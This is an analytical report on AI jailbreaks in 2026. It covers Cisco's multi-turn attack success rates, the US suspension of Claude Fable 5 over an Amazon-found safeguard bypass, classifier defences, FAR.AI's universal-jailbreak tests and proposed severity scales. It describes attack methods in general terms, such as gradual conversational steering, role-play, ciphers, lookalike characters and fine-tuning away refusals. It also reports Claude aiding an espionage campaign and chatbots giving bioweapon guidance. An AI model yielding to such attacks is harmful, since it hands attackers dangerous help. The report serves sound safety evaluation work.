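It is unclear which result applies better to GTG-1002. Its operators didn't need a cipher, because the tasks looked like ordinary security work. Their deception may have barely reduced Claude's ability, and the invented findings may just be the kind of mistake Claude made at the time.

### Where the 88% comes from

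A model that keeps its abilities is dangerous only if attackers can get it to answer. In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported attack success rates of up to 88%. The article combines two separate pieces of work by Cisco, the network equipment company.

The Wall Street Journal described tests in which Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards on biological weapons in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, by gradually steering the conversation. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* repeats the same account and gives no success rate.

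The 88% figure comes from *Proprietary Problems*, a report by Conley and Chang (2026) that Cisco published in May. Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models on many kinds of forbidden content, from hate speech to murder. Across all categories, 88.30% of attacks succeeded against one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. The report gives no rate for biological weapons. A rate for each model would have been imprecise, because most categories had only five attacks per model and a single success would change the rate by 20 points.

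The report is more useful as evidence about attackers' persistence. Conley and Chang compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could reply to each refusal.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
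| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |

Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than with single prompts, by 26 to 35 points, so the choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. Reasoning halved the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok, although it had given the much smaller Qwen3-14B little protection against role-play. Role-play was the most successful of the five strategies that Conley and Chang compared, with an average success rate of 29.89% across the models.

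Cisco's researchers deliberately included difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product may have. They also used existing labels to determine what counted as a success, and they warn against reading the rates as a measure of actual harm. Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a security product for AI systems, which Chang and Varakantam (2026) promote in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*. This is no reason to dismiss the measurements, but independent replication would be more useful than another test by a vendor.

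### From an answered question to real harm

Even an accurate jailbreak success rate for questions about biological weapons would only measure how often the chatbot answers. Those answers might be wrong or repeat what a textbook says, and the person asking would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out an attack.

Experts who have read such answers disagree about how much they add. *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (SFist, 2026) reports that the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who tested a chatbot for its developer, said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. That is more than a search engine does. The same article reports experts' view that an attack would still take significant expertise. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a case in which a chatbot wrote several thousand words resembling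 a laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus, but experts found technical errors in the text. Most experts consider a major biological catastrophe unlikely, according to *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The Star, 2026), though even an unlikely catastrophe can be worth guarding against if it would kill enough people.

The developers are also uncertain whether their models would help novices develop biological weapons. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it added safeguards even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

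The harm from a jailbreak depends on the capability gain, the difference between what an attacker can achieve with the jailbroken model and with the best other tools. The jailbreak tax doesn't measure this, because it compares the jailbroken model with the same model working normally. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored 87.3% on GPQA Diamond. If the attacker's best alternative were an unrestricted model as good as Opus 4.5, which scored 83.3%, the jailbreak would add 4 points. If the alternative were only as good as Haiku 4.5, the jailbreak would add almost 23 points, even though the jailbreak tax would be the same.

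A direct test would assign the same practical task to two groups of novices. One group would use the jailbroken model, and the other would use everything else they could find. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute because knowing the right answer is different from making an experiment work.

### Other ways to get the same help

Some people get dangerous answers without any special prompt. Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after the summer of 2025, and some received step-by-step guides, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved.

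An attacker can also download an open-weight model, whose internal numbers the developer has published. In earlier tests by Cisco, the success rate of attacks carried out over a conversation ranged from 25.86% against Google's open-weight model to 92.78% against Mistral's, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. VentureBeat's *AI models block 87% of single attacks but just 8%* reports that the gap in success rates between conversations and single prompts exceeded 70 percentage points for models from Qwen, Mistral and Meta.

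Someone with a copy of the model may not need a jailbreak prompt, because further training can remove the refusals. Nikolić and colleagues found that this reduced the model's ability almost not at all. The attacker may have to accept a weaker model than the best commercial ones, but avoids the provider's classifiers, logs and account bans. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, makes this point about monitoring in an interview by 田渕 (2026), *AIは何度も話しかけると“落ちる” ガードレール突破検証で分かった最も安全なLLM*. When a model runs on the attacker's own computer, no prompts reach a provider, and investigators have to rely on other evidence such as network traffic. If GTG-1002 had worked that way, Anthropic would have had nothing to detect, and the victims would have had to discover the break-ins themselves.

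## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards of one of them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic objected that weaker models could already do everything the bypass had unlocked, so much of the dispute was about whether the bypass added any capability those models lacked.

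### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and only its strong safeguards kept users from Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits such flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

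According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's calls to Washington came immediately before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on its own initiative. One of Politico's sources suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* adds that Anthropic would have needed a licence to transfer the models to any foreign national.

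The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone that day and kept its older models running. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to shut off the two models and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

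A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, but the government published no order or rule specific to the models. Bright Defense notes that the government also hasn't disclosed how much evidence it required or how a company could appeal. Most of what outsiders know about the bypass therefore comes from Anthropic, which had reason to present it as minor.

### How serious the bypass was

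Anthropic wrote in its statement of 12 June that the technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had seen it used to identify a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. After more than two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same work to other models, and many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is an open model, so people who wanted this kind of help could still get it while Fable 5 was offline.

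This is good evidence that the reported answers added little to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence about the technique. If weaker models find the same flaws, those flaws were easy to find, and the technique might also have worked on harder ones. Anthropic states that it exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe a test on flaws that only Mythos could find. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, a government could reasonably worry about what other abilities a bypass might expose. We don't know whether the Commerce Department reasoned this way. The worry also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to trusted partners.

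Anthropic's description of the bypass as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also hard to reconcile with its own rules. A list it published after the redeployment includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. By that list, the one exploit demonstration went beyond routine defence. Anthropic's better argument is that many other models could produce the same demonstration.

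Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most and calls the government's response disproportionate, though it admits knowing little about the specifics. It also reports that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by the case, held back the public release of GPT-5.6 in favour of a staggered one.

Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer, because all their safeguards have such gaps. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts. The warning is right only if the government would recall a model over any narrow jailbreak, which outsiders can't check until the government discloses its threshold.

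No independent body judged the case by a common standard. Amazon reported the bypass, the Commerce Department acted on it, and Anthropic assessed its own model. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Governments therefore have no agreed threshold for acting.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, examined both Fable 5's original safeguards and their replacements. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department restricted the model. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it includes no test results. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI independently verified the new classifier's block rate,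 a stronger claim than Anthropic's post makes.

### How a classifier differs from an instruction

Anthropic responded to the bypass by training a new classifier. The method behind its classifiers dates from early 2025, when the company published a paper on Constitutional Classifiers.

The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules permit questions about the properties of household chemicals but forbid questions about how to purify a restricted chemical. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* explains that Anthropic used these rules to create artificial training examples of both kinds, then trained one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the chatbot writes.

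These classifiers also start from written rules, but the rules take effect during training. A chatbot has to weigh a rule against the user's text, and a role-play prompt exploits this by pitting the chatbot's helpfulness against its caution. A classifier only sorts text into permitted and forbidden, so it has no such conflict to exploit. The attacker can influence the output classifier only through what the chatbot writes.

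A jailbreak prompt against a protected model therefore has to make the chatbot give a harmful answer while keeping the classifiers from flagging the request or the answer. Ciphers can do both, but they often incur a jailbreak tax, meaning that the model's answers get worse.

Techzine is more critical and describes all such safeguards as "words guarding words". It is right that a classifier's judgement is probabilistic, like the chatbot's, and Anthropic itself warns that users can sometimes trick classifiers with unusual prompts. But an attacker still has to fool both the classifier and the chatbot.

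Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Anthropic's figures from a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, in which classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers raised the share of refused requests by less than one percentage point but increased computing costs by nearly 24%.

Those prompts were a fixed set, and many other defences have looked stronger against fixed sets than they were. The human testing is more convincing. Through HackerOne, a bug-bounty company, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the system without finding a universal jailbreak. The result provides little evidence about narrow jailbreaks, which were not the target. Anthropic then put a version online for a week in February 2025 so that anyone could attack it.

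Kumari writes that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals, like the probes in Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers++. OpenAI's classifiers can interrupt an answer or stop the model from using a tool. The UK's AI Security Institute later found an automated method that evaded classifiers already in use.

### The safety margin

A classifier needs a cutoff somewhere between clearly safe and clearly harmful requests. Anthropic deliberately sets it cautiously, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

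For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
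| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The second category includes much of the daily work of security professionals, whom companies hire to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The text of a request can't show whether the person asking has the company's permission.

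The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A prompt that gets slightly past the safeguards may unlock only requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution. The company calls this a minor jailbreak, and said on 30 June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor. Its more serious categories are narrow jailbreaks that unlock harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks.

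This protection blocks many harmless requests because they vastly outnumber harmful ones. In another invented example, 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. If a wider margin raises those rates to 99% and 3%, the classifier catches four more harmful requests and blocks about 25,000 more harmless ones. Whether the wider margin is worthwhile depends on how much damage those four requests could do.

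Fable 5's users immediately noticed the drawbacks of its filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports how the filters affected independent tests of Fable 5. The model scored 93.18% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the second-best result, but fell to 55.56% and 94th place when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers. The safeguards must therefore have intervened on roughly four in ten questions.

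The safeguards intervened less often on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% on the same test.

### What the new classifier changed

The classifier that Anthropic added in June blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. This limit matters because a 99% block rate alone would not stop a persistent attacker.

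The figure also applies only to the reported technique. After OpenAI blocked the old DAN prompts on GPT-3.5, small wording changes made the most effective ones work again. A classifier trained to recognise a type of behaviour should be harder to get around than one that recognises particular prompts, and Anthropic says its new classifier targets the behaviour. The company has not published a success rate for attackers who adapt to that classifier.

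As a trade-off, the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This was almost unavoidable because the technique consisted of asking the model to fix code, which many programmers do all day.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities, so someone who repeats Amazon's request may now get much the same answer from it, unless its own safeguards intervene. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers no new capability, the new classifier may have reassured the government but can hardly have reduced what attackers can do.

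Anthropic has since both narrowed and widened the margin. In August 2026, it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the biology classifier would block far fewer harmless requests than at launch. In September, it released Fable 5.1 with a wider margin because the model was more capable at cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that the updated safeguards still produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, although they trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though this does not rule out less serious ones.

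### What outside attackers found

Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations to attack Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak. The company still expects somebody to find one eventually, and says it aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to detect successful ones quickly. For that purpose it keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, a policy it says has lost it goodwill.

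Resilient Cyber cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST. He extended Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems in mathematics, to conclude that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Like the structural argument against written rules, the proof establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it.

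The AI security nonprofit FAR.AI tried to measure that effort directly. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. They tested each of four models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, among others. The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in one of these areas.

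| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

This outside test supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's safeguards were unusually strong. The $14,200 spent on the unsuccessful search is a lower limit on the cost of a jailbreak. FAR.AI also describes the attacks as basic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that the accompanying minimum standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already use.

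GPT-5.6 Sol had a clean test result, but in August AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reported that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Fable 5 had the same result in FAR.AI's test, so it could have a similar weakness that the 1,500 attacks missed. The test also didn't look for narrow jailbreaks like the one in Amazon's report.

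In the summer of 2026, a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with lookalike characters, fictional stories and other techniques. Resilient Cyber treats the jailbreak as alleged, and the claim remains unverified. To confirm it, an independent tester would have to repeat the techniques and check that the answers were harmful and that Fable 5 wrote them, because the service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

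### A scale for severity

There was no common standard, so in July Anthropic proposed one by publishing an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

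A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large gain in speed for experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
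| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The first axis, capability gain, depends on whether the answers would help someone who already knows cybersecurity. The third, ease of weaponization, depends on how much skill with chatbots the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other, for example if anyone can use it but it produces only beginner's material.

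Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the two, and the model was supposed to replace that expert. By this reasoning, the passwords and findings that Claude invented during the 2025 espionage campaign would have lowered the capability gain it gave the attackers.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can't lower this level, but they might raise it if no fix is available soon, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, or if a single answer is severe enough to justify a response by itself. The only exception to adding the scores is when the capability gain is zero. The scoring then stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use or find.

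Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program used by a huge number of servers. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on those servers.

Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large. The breadth score would be zero if the technique worked only on this flaw, but reviewers could still raise the final level. Anthropic gives a new critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an answer severe enough for them to do so.

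If the same prompt produced the same answer today, the jailbreak would get CJS-0. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain would be zero.

By the same reasoning, the bypass that led to the suspension would probably get CJS-0. It was easy to use, and a simple description soon appeared in the press, so it might score high on the last two axes. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the capability gain was zero and the other scores don't count. Applying the scale would therefore settle the June dispute in Anthropic's favour, on the axis the company had already used to make its case. Capability gain is a sensible thing to measure, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but it makes it important who chooses and tests the comparison models, and whether they try the technique on hard problems as well as easy ones.

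Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's severity level can also fall while the world becomes more dangerous. If several companies release poorly protected models that can find dangerous flaws, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a well-protected model gains the attacker little. FAR.AI's results suggest that this could happen, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can turn to a model that costs less than $300 to break. The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, which is useful for deciding what to fix first, but a government may also want to know the total danger.

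### Criticism and a revised version

Resilient Cyber welcomes a common scale but expects it to repeat the mistakes made with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies set their repair deadlines by CVSS scores. Those scores measure how severe a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced them with a method that considers such factors.

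The jailbreak scale has a similar gap. A technique would get the same score whether it worked on a customer-service chatbot or on a model that controls a company's servers, where it could do far more damage. The scale also doesn't account for critical limits enforced outside the model, which OWASP recommends and which would greatly reduce the damage. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't make the necessary adjustments for their own systems, as happened with CVSS.

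The author also objects that the scale is written by the companies whose models it rates. He would prefer an independent home such as OWASP, which is already working on a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and he discloses that he is a founding member of that project. The objection is still fair, particularly because the scale would have cleared Anthropic in its own dispute with the government. Techzine likewise describes Anthropic as trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry.

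In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework uses nearly the same four axes as Anthropic's draft and scores each from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope make up a severity rating, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up a likelihood rating. The two ratings together give a final level from low to critical.

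The Forum defines some of the scores more concretely than Anthropic does. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. It gets the top score for scope if it works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. A jailbreak could therefore get the top score for scope without being universal in FAR.AI's sense.

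Capability gain again limits the final rating, and the baseline again changes as other tools improve. The Forum adds that developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero through their usual policies and security ratings, and that a zero doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless.

The new version only partly addresses the criticism of ownership, because more companies now share the work but still rate their own models. The four scores also omit the circumstances of each deployment. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.
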